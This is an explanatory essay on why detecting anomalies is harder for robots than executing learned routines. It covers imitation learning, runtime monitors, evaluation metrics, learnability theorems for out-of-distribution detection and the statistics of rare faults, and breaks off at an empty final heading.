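# Why perceiving anomalies is harder for robots than executing learned routines

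## Routines, anomalies and how detection is measured

Anomaly detection in robotics means noticing, while a robot works, that something is not normal for its task. Engineers can teach a robot the task by recording people performing it and training a neural network to reproduce what they did, but no recording covers everything that might go wrong. Whether this makes detecting anomalies harder than performing the task depends largely on how one defines "anomaly" and "harder".

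A robot arm might pick items off a table and put them into a box, normally handling thirty products under the lighting of one warehouse. Then someone leaves a shoe among the products, a carton arrives crushed, grease smears the camera, or a bottle slips out of the gripper halfway to the box. These events have little in common except that none of them appears in the examples the arm learned from.

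### How a robot learns a routine

The arm runs on a *policy*, a trained function that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. In imitation learning, an operator repeatedly steers the arm through the task while a computer records each camera image and the movement the operator chose at that moment. Training then adjusts the policy's network until, given a recorded image, it outputs something close to the recorded movement. In each attempt at the task, called a *rollout*, the policy repeatedly takes in an image and outputs a movement until the item is in the box or on the floor.

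The demonstrations both train the robot and define its task. Nobody has to write down what counts as a good grip or a proper place in the box, because the recordings show it. This makes it easy to check progress by running the arm a few hundred more times on the same kind of item and counting the successes.

A factory trial reported by Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* suggests how little data a robot can need to learn a routine. Their arm pushes cables into holes in a motor's circuit board, with 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare, and solders them in place, a job the factory had left to skilled workers. For the insertion, the team recorded 185 demonstrations totalling under 20 minutes. Five of these showed the arm how to recover from errors that the first version of the policy had made. In a run of 5 hours and 10 minutes on a working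 production line, 322 of 324 insert-and-solder operations succeeded. Pre-programmed motions did the predictable parts of the work, so this result reflects a hybrid system, and it comes from one run on one line.

Some newer policies, called vision-language-action models, are built on a large model trained on images and text, and take a written instruction along with the camera images. The demonstrations still specify the job. Kim and colleagues trained one such model on the same recordings of cable insertion to compare it with their own controller.

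Most of what went wrong in the factory lay outside the demonstrations. Solder jammed in the feeder. The operator twice forgot to load cables, and the system could not check for them. The two failed operations had a subtler cause. A cable tip caught on the edge of its hole, bent, snapped in and vibrated. During the vibration it sat deep enough for the success detector to register a finished insertion, so the policy stopped and the cable settled half seated. A check for an empty holder is easy to build once someone has thought of it, and the team added monitoring afterwards.

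### What an anomaly is

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that lies far from some idea of what is normal. In mathematical form, let p⁺(x) be the probability density with which normal operation produces the observation x. The anomalies are then the set

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

that is, everything for which this density is no higher than a small threshold τ. The formula mentions only normal operation. Nothing in it describes shoes or grease.

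The definition is useful only if normal observations lie close together in a limited region, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Anomalies can lie anywhere else. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) likewise say in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* that, for robots that learn by imitation, demonstrations supply a usable definition of normal, but there is no limit to the possible deviations from it.

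The range of things a detector must reject depends on the job. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a detector that must reject anything that is not a hot dog, including steak, rice and cats. They add that practical systems usually work in narrower settings, such as inspecting one product on one assembly line. A picking arm in a warehouse falls somewhere between these two cases.

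An ordinary classifier learns from examples of every class it must tell apart. Ruff and colleagues note that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do seldom cover all the ways of being anomalous. So the usual approach is to train on normal demonstrations alone and flag whatever deviates from them. Researchers call this a *one-class* problem, and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes it as the standard framing for robot failures.

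The program that does the flagging is a *runtime monitor*. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that robots need one because designers usually train perception networks on a closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to a known category. Once the robot is in service, it also has no correct answers to check its outputs against. A policy that has learned thirty products will still output some movement when the camera shows something else, such as a shoe. A monitor can at least stop the arm or hand control to a person.

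### Anomaly, fault and failure

An *anomaly* is an input or event that differs from what is normal for the task, whether or not it does harm. A *fault* is a defect in the robot itself. A *failure* is an attempt in which the robot does not complete the task, or does it unsafely.

An anomaly, a fault and a failure can each occur without the others. A fly landing on the table, an example from Rolland and colleagues, is an anomaly, but nothing is wrong with the arm and the bottle reaches the box. A scratch that was already on the lens when the operator recorded the demonstrations is a fault, but it appears in every training image, so it is normal relative to the data, and the arm works well with it. A policy that succeeds 98 times in 100 fails twice, quite possibly on clean images of familiar bottles with every part working.

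Many anomalies are harmless. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) point out that a robot can behave oddly quite often without ever failing, and that each needless alarm distracts the operator and eventually reduces their trust. They also describe a borderline case in which water from a passing car covers a lidar, a laser range sensor, for a few seconds. The sensor works as designed, but its data are useless. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is a fault, but the robot has to ignore the data either way.

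Rolland and colleagues measured how harmless anomalies affect a detector's false alarm rate while a robot soldered under a learned policy. They labelled both harmless anomalies, such as stray screws on the work surface, and failures, such as a dropped soldering iron. When they relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal, without changing the detector's output, the share of normal frames that raised no alarm fell by 23%. To reduce these false alarms, they passed every alarm to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, along with a description of the task, a matching frame from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious region. With this filter, the system caught 85.8% of the failures and raised no alarm on 74.8% of the harmless observations.

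Test sets differ on this point. *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark of robot-arm videos, labels only physical failures, such as drops, collisions and wrong placements. It relies on anomaly detection to find them, which assumes that failures look unusual.

### Shifted data and the limits of one model

Data from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*, and data from a different source are *out-of-distribution*. Researchers distinguish two kinds of out-of-distribution change. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs x change, but their relation to the right answers y, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, grease dims the picture of the bottle, but the bottle still belongs in the box. Under *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a kind of thing that was absent from training, such as the shoe, and none of the known answers fits. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*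 (2024) treats these shifts as independent axes and illustrates them with street scenes. A familiar street at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle is a semantic shift if training included no bicycles.

The crushed carton and the slipped bottle fit this scheme badly. A crushed carton is a familiar object with a changed appearance if the job is to pack cartons, but a new kind of object if the job is to pack saleable cartons. The slip is abnormal only because of when it happens, since an empty gripper is normal on the way to the table but not on the way to the box. Ruff and colleagues call this a *contextual* anomaly, and a monitor that scores one image at a time can miss it.

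*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) separates two ideas that the term "out-of-distribution" can blur. A distribution shift is a change in a whole population of data, such as when a warehouse changes its lighting, and it may or may not raise a model's average error. A *domain of competence* is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model's outputs can be trusted. A model may still work well under the new lighting, and it may also fail without any shift, on an input that was rare in its finite training set.

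Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how far detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting a classifier's errors. They first brightened an image classifier's test photographs step by step. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no clear point at which the photographs stopped being in-distribution. Then they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every image from a foreign source and accepts all others, and tested it with two classifiers on 27 collections of novel, degraded or maliciously altered images. Even on the novel objects, where the detector ought to do best, it missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most tests, because those errors were on ordinary images. It would miss a larger share in service if foreign images were rarer there than in the tests,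 since errors on ordinary images would make up more of the total. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based landing, makes the same distinction and treats unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error.

Sinha and colleagues extend the analysis from a single model to the whole robot. A delivery drone can overlook a strange bird in the distance without consequence, but if it overlooks a nearby tree at speed, it will crash. They want engineers to ask whether a monitor can predict that the whole system will perform badly before it does, and whether the robot then has something safe to do. The picking arm can usually just stop, but the drone needs a safe place to land, which rules out a busy road.

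### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most monitors compute an *anomaly score*, a number for how unusual an input seems, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a *threshold*. For example, in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), an arm reaches for a door handle while a network turns each camera frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, its *features*. The distance between these lists serves as the anomaly score. To choose a threshold, the researchers labelled 692 frames, a fifth of them anomalous (a hand or object in the way, or a deviating movement), and set it at 29.7. The monitor still missed a collision between the gripper and the handle, presumably because a gripper hitting a handle looks much like one about to grasp it.

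Ten invented scores from the picking arm are enough to show how people grade a monitor.

| Event | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary picks | normal | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 |
| Ordinary pick with glare on the bottle | normal | 40 |
| Slipped grip | anomaly | 18 |
| Crushed carton | anomaly | 35 |
| Shoe | anomaly | 60 |
| Smeared camera | anomaly | 90 |

With the threshold at 30, three of the four anomalies raise an alarm, a *detection rate* of 75%. One of the six normal picks also raises an alarm, a *false alarm rate* of 17%. A threshold of 50 removes the false alarm but misses the crushed carton. A threshold of 16 detects all four anomalies but also stops the arm on two of the six normal picks.

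AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It measures how well the scores separate anomalies from normal cases without fixing a threshold, and it equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. The four anomalies and six normal picks here form 24 pairs. The shoe and the smeared camera each outscore all six normal picks, the carton outscores five and the slip outscores four. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

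FPR@95 is a stricter measure. It is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold is set so that at least 95% of normal inputs pass. The name is misleading because tests of out-of-distribution detection commonly count *normal* as the positive class, so a false positive is an anomaly that passes as normal. With only six normal picks, all six have to pass, which raises the threshold to 40. The slip and the carton then pass too, so FPR@95 is 50%, a poor result for the same ten scores that gave a good 0.875 on the other measure.

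Engineers have no labelled set of the anomalies a robot will meet in service. *Conformal prediction* doesn't need one, because it sets the threshold from normal cases alone. Suppose an engineer has 19 normal scores and sets the threshold at the highest. If the next normal case comes from the same source, each of the twenty scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a one in twenty chance of exceeding the threshold. This caps the false alarm rate at 5%, but it does not guarantee any particular detection rate.

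This imbalance applies to detectors generally. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate and rank detectors on a shared data set, but they cannot obtain an absolute detection rate, because no representative sample of the unknown exists. They can do better for a departure they foresee. If driving abroad made up half of all out-of-scope use of a German driving system, a location check that caught 99% of it would by itself detect 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. The 75% in the example above is the detection rate for a shoe, a carton, some grease and a slip, and is little guide to whether the detector would catch a different anomaly, such as a wasp.

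### Three senses of "harder"

Detecting anomalies might be harder than executing a routine in the sense that it comes with weaker guarantees. Test rollouts of a routine give an estimate of how often it will succeed at further work of the same kind, but there is no comparable estimate of how well a detector will catch anomalies in general.

Detecting anomalies might also require data that is harder to collect. Rolland and colleagues review a method in which a robot collects examples of its own failures and needs about 2,000 trajectories, or two hours of recording, to train a classifier. Two hours is not long, but the robot can collect only failures it can cause itself, which excludes anomalies such as a shoe on the table.

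Detection might also be harder in the sense that it shows *lower measured performance* than execution when people test both. It can be harder in one sense but not in another. For example, a light beam across a cable holder is cheap and will probably outperform the policy that inserts the cables, even though no theorem covers the things the beam wasn't designed to detect.

Success rates and detection scores can't be compared directly. In the factory trial, 99.4% of operations succeeded, while the detector of Rolland and colleagues reached an AUROC of 86.7% on soldering and 70.5% on a more varied set of ten tasks. These figures don't show that detection is the weaker skill, because AUROC measures how often a detector scores an anomalous example above a normal one, not how often it succeeds at a task. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, whereas random movements would insert practically no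 cables. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, although rarity largely determines how many alarms are false. A fair test would use the same robot and the same rollouts, and count how many rollouts succeed, how many of the failing ones raise an alarm in time, and how many good ones the monitor interrupts.

Proofs in learning theory show what no detector can guarantee without further assumptions, and the statistics of rare events show how much data is needed. Evidence of measured performance comes from tests on labelled images, experiments with faulty sensors and with robots that monitor their own tasks, trials in which language models judge odd scenes, and the service records of driverless taxis.

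## What learning theory proves about inputs never seen in training

Learning theory studies how many examples an algorithm needs before the rule it learns is reliable. In ordinary supervised learning, an algorithm trains on labelled examples and is then applied to new inputs from the same source, and the theory gives a number of examples that is enough for any source. No such number exists for detecting inputs from a source that was absent from training. Whether an algorithm can learn to detect these anomalies at all depends on what one assumes about them.

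### The guarantee for inputs from the same source

Suppose a gripper can hold any object whose width lies between two limits, and an algorithm has to find these limits from objects labelled "held" or "dropped". Its rule can be any interval of widths. An engineer picks a tolerable error rate ε, say 1%, and a tolerable chance δ, say 5%, that unrepresentative examples will lead to a rule with a higher error rate. The theory then gives a number n of labelled examples after which, with a probability of at least 95%, the algorithm's rule errs on at most 1% of new objects. The same n works whatever the mix of widths, provided that the new objects come from the same source as the examples. Researchers call this *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

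The set of rules has to be limited, because an algorithm that can choose any rule can fit all its examples and still be wrong everywhere else. The usual measure of such a set is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. They can accept or reject two widths in all four combinations, but with three widths they can't accept the outer two and reject the middle one. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classical result that a set of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε.

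They then ask what happens if the algorithm is trained only on positive examples, such as objects that the gripper held, but must still classify objects of both kinds. Leslie Valiant raised this problem when he introduced PAC learning in 1984, remarking that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but that one may prefer not to do so for non-elephants.

For intervals, losing the negative examples hardly matters. The algorithm can choose the smallest interval that contains all n positive examples, which never extends beyond the true limits. A new positive example falls outside this interval only if it is the lowest or highest of the n + 1 positive examples. The probability of that is at most 2/(n + 1), so with 199 examples the expected error on positives is at most 1%.

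Now suppose there are two readings, such as width and weight, and the rule is a straight line with the acceptable objects on one side. The VC dimension is 3, so the rule can be learned from labelled examples, but not from positive examples alone. If the positive examples all lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any other point on the circle from all of them, so the examples never determine whether that point is acceptable. In general, as Ben-David and colleagues recount, positive examples are enough only if the intersections of the rules also have a finite VC dimension. Intersecting straight-line rules gives polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any selection of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite.

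### Training on normal data and testing on a mixture

Out-of-distribution detection has the same one-sided training data. In the set-up of Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the algorithm trains on examples from a normal source. At test time, a fraction α of the inputs comes from an abnormal source that the algorithm has never sampled. If the only task is to tell normal from abnormal, the detector's risk is

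R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the false alarm rate and R_out is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts. For example, if a tenth of the inputs are abnormal, a detector with 2% false alarms that misses 30% of anomalies has a risk of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. A detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 0.1.

Detection is *learnable* for a collection of source pairs if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk its set of rules allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. In supervised learning, the collection can include every source, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for the collection of all source pairs.

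The theorem for the collection of all pairs relies on sources that overlap. Suppose normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and abnormal readings from 0.5 to 1.5, so a reading between 0.5 and 1 can be either. If a tenth of the inputs are anomalies, it is best to accept readings in the overlap, which gives a risk of 0.05. If nine tenths are anomalies, it is best to reject them, with the same risk. The wrong choice gives a risk of 0.45 in either case. The training data contain no abnormal readings and no information about α, the proportion of anomalies, so the algorithm cannot learn which choice is right, however much data it has. The theorem holds for any set of rules that offers more than one way of dividing normal from abnormal.

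Grading the detector by AUROC removes α from the problem, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for that measure. The ranking of inputs that best separates normal cases from anomalies depends on the kind of anomaly, and normal data don't indicate which kind will occur.

Overlap is common in robotics when a monitor receives too little information. The empty gripper, for example, is ambiguous if the monitor has only single images, but not if it also receives the stage of the task. The engineer can fix the problem in this case by adding an input, so the theorem is less discouraging than it sounds.

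### Why separate sources are not enough

Even if no input can be both normal and abnormal, normal examples alone may not determine how to classify a new input. Suppose a monitor reads a single number, and its training data contain three normal readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Perhaps every reading from 0 to 1 is normal, and anomalies give readings above 1. Or perhaps only readings within 0.05 of those three values are normal, and anomalies fall in the gaps between them. Both possibilities fit the data and keep normal and abnormal readings separate, but a reading of 0.35 is normal under the first and abnormal under the second.

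More data would soon decide between these two. If readings really spread evenly from 0 to 1, each has a 30% chance of landing in one of the three narrow intervals, so the chance that ten more readings all do so is about six in a million. But however many readings the monitor collects, a set of narrower intervals will also fit them. After 100 readings, for example, one can draw an interval of width 0.001 around each. These intervals fit every reading but cover at most a tenth of the line, leaving the rest for anomalies. A detector that accepts readings in the gaps will miss every anomaly if only the intervals are normal, while one that rejects them will raise an alarm on at least 90% of normal readings if those spread evenly over the whole range.

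Most people would find the account with 100 tiny intervals absurd because they expect normal readings to fill a simple region. They would probably be right to find it absurd, but the readings alone do not establish that expectation.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for the collection of all separate pairs if the rules have a finite VC dimension, can accept infinitely many inputs and can reject any given input. Their version of the result for AUROC does not require infinitely many inputs. For ranking rules with a VC dimension of one million, it applies once there are a few hundred million possible inputs, far fewer than the 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

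Detection also becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the learner can choose from nearly every possible rule. The number of possible digital images is finite, but this doesn't help much. One detector that meets this standard accepts only images identical to ones it has already seen, so its false alarms become rare only when its training set is comparable in size to the set of all possible images.

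Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result for separate sources by showing that it holds with no limits on the rules. No algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair of separate sources, where α is the fraction of inputs that are abnormal. If a tenth of inputs are abnormal, this bound is 0.09, only slightly lower than the risk of 0.1 for a detector that never raises an alarm.

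Their proof uses simple rules of the form "everything between 0 and 1 is normal except one point". These have a VC dimension of 1, since no rule rejects two points. An algorithm can learn such a rule from a single labelled anomaly, which reveals the excluded point. If the training data contain only normal readings, the algorithm can't distinguish the excluded point from the normal points that are also absent from the data. This refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for detection whenever some available rule makes no errors.

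Knowing the exact probability density of normal data would not be enough to build a detector that works against every kind of anomaly. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider tests that use this density to compute one score from one input. They prove that if the score discards some information about the input, the test does no better than guessing against some abnormal sources. *GradPCA* (2025), a paper on a detection method, contains a short theorem to the same effect and recommends testing instead whether an input lies in the region that normal data can occupy.

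One of the examples that Zhang and colleagues construct can be applied to a robot. Suppose the speed errors of two wheels are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. The density of a pair of errors then depends only on its distance from (0, 0). If a fault makes the two errors always equal but leaves the distribution of that distance unchanged, the density scores of faulty readings have exactly the same distribution as those of normal ones, and no threshold separates them. An engineer who expected this fault would find it quickly by subtracting one error from the other, but that test would miss faults that shift both errors by the same amount. The theorem covers only tests that judge one reading at a time. A monitor that compared many successive readings would detect that the errors always matched.

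### What a minimum distance restores

Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, and look for assumptions under which theory and practice agree. One is that normal and abnormal inputs lie more than some known distance r apart. The detector can then safely accept every input within r of a normal training example, because no anomaly can be that close.

With r = 0.1, the readings 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 make the detector accept 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.9. It still rejects 0.35, perhaps wrongly. As normal readings accumulate, the balls around them fill every gap where normal readings occur with any frequency, and the detector never accepts an anomaly. The account with 100 tiny intervals is no longer possible, because it placed anomalies less than 0.1 from normal readings.

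How many readings this takes depends on how far the normal region extends. If it runs from 0 to 1, ten cells of width 0.1 cover it. The detector accepts a whole cell if any training reading falls in it, so false alarms come only from cells without training readings. With k cells and n training readings, the expected false alarm rate is at most k/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. For ten cells, 368 training readings bring it down to 1%, however the normal readings are distributed among the cells.

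This is *uniform* learnability, in which the number of examples needed is known in advance and is the same for every pair of sources the assumptions allow. If nobody knows how far the normal region extends, there could be ten cells or ten million, and no fixed number of examples is enough. Detection is then only *non-uniformly* learnable, meaning that the algorithm still succeeds for each pair of sources, but the number of examples it needs depends on the pair. It can keep collecting normal readings until new ones rarely raise an alarm. Engineers can still build a monitor this way, but they can't know beforehand how much data they will have to collect.

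Garov and Chaudhuri consider several other assumptions. In the table below, a *convex* region is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumption about normal and abnormal inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the width of the normal region has a known limit |
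| They never overlap, and the density of either source can't change faster than a known rate | Yes | Only if the width of the normal region has a known limit |
| They never overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| They never overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even if the width has a known limit |

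On a line, a convex region is an interval, and taking the smallest interval around the examples works as it did for the gripper. In a plane, the corresponding method takes the smallest convex shape around the examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this method fails on a disc with nearly all its normal inputs on the rim. Any finite number of examples gives a polygon whose corners touch the rim and whose sides cut inside it, so the detector rejects almost every new normal input. Requiring normal inputs to have a density rules out this case, because the rim has no area and a density therefore gives it no probability. But a source can still put nearly all its probability in a thin band along the rim. The detector needs more examples as the band gets thinner, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every source.

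The guarantee for a minimum distance also weakens quickly as inputs become more complex. Suppose a monitor reads the angles of six joints, each scaled from 0 to 1, and measures distance by the largest difference in any one angle. There are then a million cells of width 0.1, and the same calculation requires nearly 37 million examples. For a camera image with thousands of pixel values, there are more cells than examples anyone could collect. Image detectors therefore usually measure distance between a network's features instead of between pixel values. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may separate normal from abnormal inputs in this way, but their proofs don't guarantee that a given network will. One also can't determine the distance r from normal data alone, because it is a distance to anomalies.

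### Why low density does not define an anomaly

Many detectors estimate how densely normal inputs cluster, as well as where they occur. This approach fits the definition by Ruff and colleagues, under which anomalies are the observations with low density. Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021) that it can fail even if the engineer knows the density exactly, because density depends on the scale used to record the input.

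Density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when there are several readings. Stretching part of a scale spreads the same probability over more length and lowers the density there. If a new reading z is computed from the old reading x by an invertible function f, then

p_new(z) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x, or in several dimensions a determinant that measures how much f expands volume.

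Suppose a reading x follows the standard bell curve. Its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.000134 at x = 4, about 3,000 times lower, so a density threshold of 0.001 flags the 4 and accepts the 0. We can also record each reading as its rank F(x), the share of all readings that lie below it (the cumulative distribution function). The reading 0 becomes 0.5, and the reading 4 becomes 0.99997. This change of scale divides the original density p(x) by the slope of F, which is also p(x), so the new density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The two readings now have equal density, and no density threshold can separate them.

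The conversion loses no information, since anyone can convert 0.99997 back to 4. Readings of 4 or more are still as rare as before, at about three in 100,000, but they have moved from a long, thin tail into a very short stretch at the end of the scale. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change of scale can give the points almost any densities, including ones that completely reverse their ranking. With two or more readings, one can even swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution.

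Engineers inherit scales from cameras and image formats, and those scales can mislead an anomaly detector. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of an image with 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. To the eye, the white pixels are the outliers. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times more colour volume than the white pixels, so the two groups have equal density, and a density threshold flags only the grey pixels.

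Le Lan and Dinh conclude that whether an event is abnormal shouldn't depend on how somebody recorded it, so a method that changes its answer with the scale must rest on an unstated assumption. One can object that a good choice of scale is itself knowledge about the task, which a detector may legitimately use. They would largely agree, as long as the engineer states and defends the choice.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection. If anomalies fall where normal inputs never occur, their density is zero, and no invertible change of scale can make it positive. A perfect density model would then separate normal from abnormal perfectly on any scale. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to images makes the density positive everywhere. Real sensors are noisy, which supports their answer, but noise is so unlikely to turn a picture of a carton into a picture of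 a shoe that the density at the shoe picture would still be practically zero in the original pixel scale. The two groups disagree more about which idealisation is closer to real images than about the mathematics.

An engineer can avoid the dependence on scale by dividing the density of normal readings by that of a *background* distribution, which represents a guess about the anomalies. A change of scale divides both densities at any given reading by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the background is a bell curve five times as wide as the normal one, the ratio is 5 at x = 0 and about 0.002 at x = 4, even after the readings are turned into ranks. This method requires someone to specify what anomalies look like. Ordinary density scoring also makes a guess, because it in effect assumes that anomalies spread evenly over whatever scale the data use.

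### The densest point may almost never occur

High density can also mislead. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on a uniformly grey image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value varies independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1, the grey image has the highest density, yet samples practically never look like it. Nearly all of them lie at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55 from it.

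This happens because probability is density multiplied by volume. The density falls with distance from the centre, but the volume available at each distance grows with the 3,071st power of that distance. The product peaks at a distance near 55, where the density is lower than at the centre by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. A detector that flags low density would therefore rate a plain grey image as the most normal input possible, although the normal source would almost never produce one.

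Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose testing for *typicality*. Their test compares an input's negative log density with the average for normal data and flags the input if the difference is large in either direction. For the bell curve, the test accepts points in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from the centre and rejects the centre itself. They hoped to explain why generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training set, sometimes assign higher density to unrelated images.

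Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the accepted set with all heads keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable. Wanting a small set that contains nearly all normal data is therefore no reason to prefer the typical set. Like density, typicality depends on the scale of the readings. Converting them to ranks makes every density equal 1, so every input is typical. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define usefully for anything but simple distributions, which makes the test difficult to apply to images directly.

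Zhang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the models estimate density badly where it hardly affects their training. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 abnormal ones that never occur. A model assigns slightly more than 1% of the probability to the abnormal images, divided evenly among them, and spreads the rest evenly over the normal ones. Each abnormal image then has a higher probability than any normal one, because there are so few abnormal images to share the misplaced probability. About 99 in 100 images the model generates are normal, but if its probabilities are used to detect anomalies, every normal image is ranked as more anomalous than every abnormal one. A model can therefore imitate normal data with only a small error and still fail completely to detect anomalies, which is one precise sense in which learning what is normal and recognising what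 isn't are different tasks.

### From the worst case to real scenes

A theorem that no detector works for every pair of sources means that each detector fails on some pair, but that pair need not be cartons and a shoe. In the proofs, anomalies fall in narrow gaps between normal readings or get exactly the same scores as normal data, and few physical causes would produce such anomalies. Fang and colleagues themselves say that detection is learnable for images when the abnormal ones clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical detectors succeed because real data have convenient properties and are closer to an average case than to the worst one.

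However, some real anomalies lie very close to normal inputs, such as the half-seated cable in the factory trial and the gripper's collision with the door handle. An engineer cannot work out from any theorem how often such cases will occur on a particular production line, because the theorems contain no information about specific objects such as cables and door handles.

The comparison with supervised learning also makes learned routines look better supported by theory than they are. The PAC guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't hold for a policy in an unfamiliar scene, just as it doesn't for a detector. It doesn't fully apply even to familiar work, because a policy's own movements determine what its camera sees next, and a small error can carry the arm into positions that no demonstration covered. The guarantee also doesn't explain why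 routines succeed in practice. Neural-network policies often have millions of adjustable weights, and the VC dimension of such a network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so the guarantee would require many millions of examples. Kim and colleagues trained their cable-inserting arm on recordings that come to at most 36,000 images, even at 30 images a second. The arm still rarely failed, and a detector may likewise work well without a proof.

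## What rarity does to data collection, testing and alarms

When no theorem guarantees that a detector works, engineers have to show that it does by testing it on anomalies, which are rare in a robot's ordinary work. Examples are therefore slow to collect and tests are slow to finish. Rarity also means that most alarms can be false, even from a monitor that seems good.

### Waiting for a fault

Suppose a gripper finger jams at random in 1 of every 10,000 picks. The chance that n picks pass without a jam is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = 0.0001. This chance drops to 5% after 29,956 picks, so an engineer who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one jam needs about 30,000 picks. For any rare fault, the number needed is close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

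A single jam provides little training data. At one jam per 10,000 picks, collecting 100 jams takes a million picks on average, or about 1.17 million to be 95% sure of getting all 100. At ten seconds a pick, a million picks take nearly four months of nonstop work. An operator can record 100 demonstrations of the routine on request, and Kim and colleagues made their 185 recordings of cable insertion in less than 20 minutes.

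These numbers are for one kind of fault. If 100 different faults each occur in 1 of 10,000 picks, about one pick in 100 goes wrong. But after 30,000 picks, about five of the 100 kinds will still not have occurred.

Engineers can stage some anomalies instead of waiting for them. For example, an engineer can put a shoe on the table and photograph it in a hundred positions in a morning. The long wait applies to anomalies that nobody has thought of or that nobody can produce safely. The calculation also ignores the tendency of real anomalies to come in clusters. One damaged pallet may deliver forty crushed cartons in an hour, but a network will learn less from them than from forty cartons crushed in different ways.

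The rule of three also works in reverse. If 30,000 picks pass without a jam, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that jams occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 picks. By the same reasoning, a detector's false alarm rate takes much less time to test than its miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, the detector must raise no alarm during 59 normal picks, which take ten minutes. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, it must catch 59 jams in a row, and the arm needs about 590,000 picks, or 68 days, to produce that many.

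### Kinds nobody has seen yet

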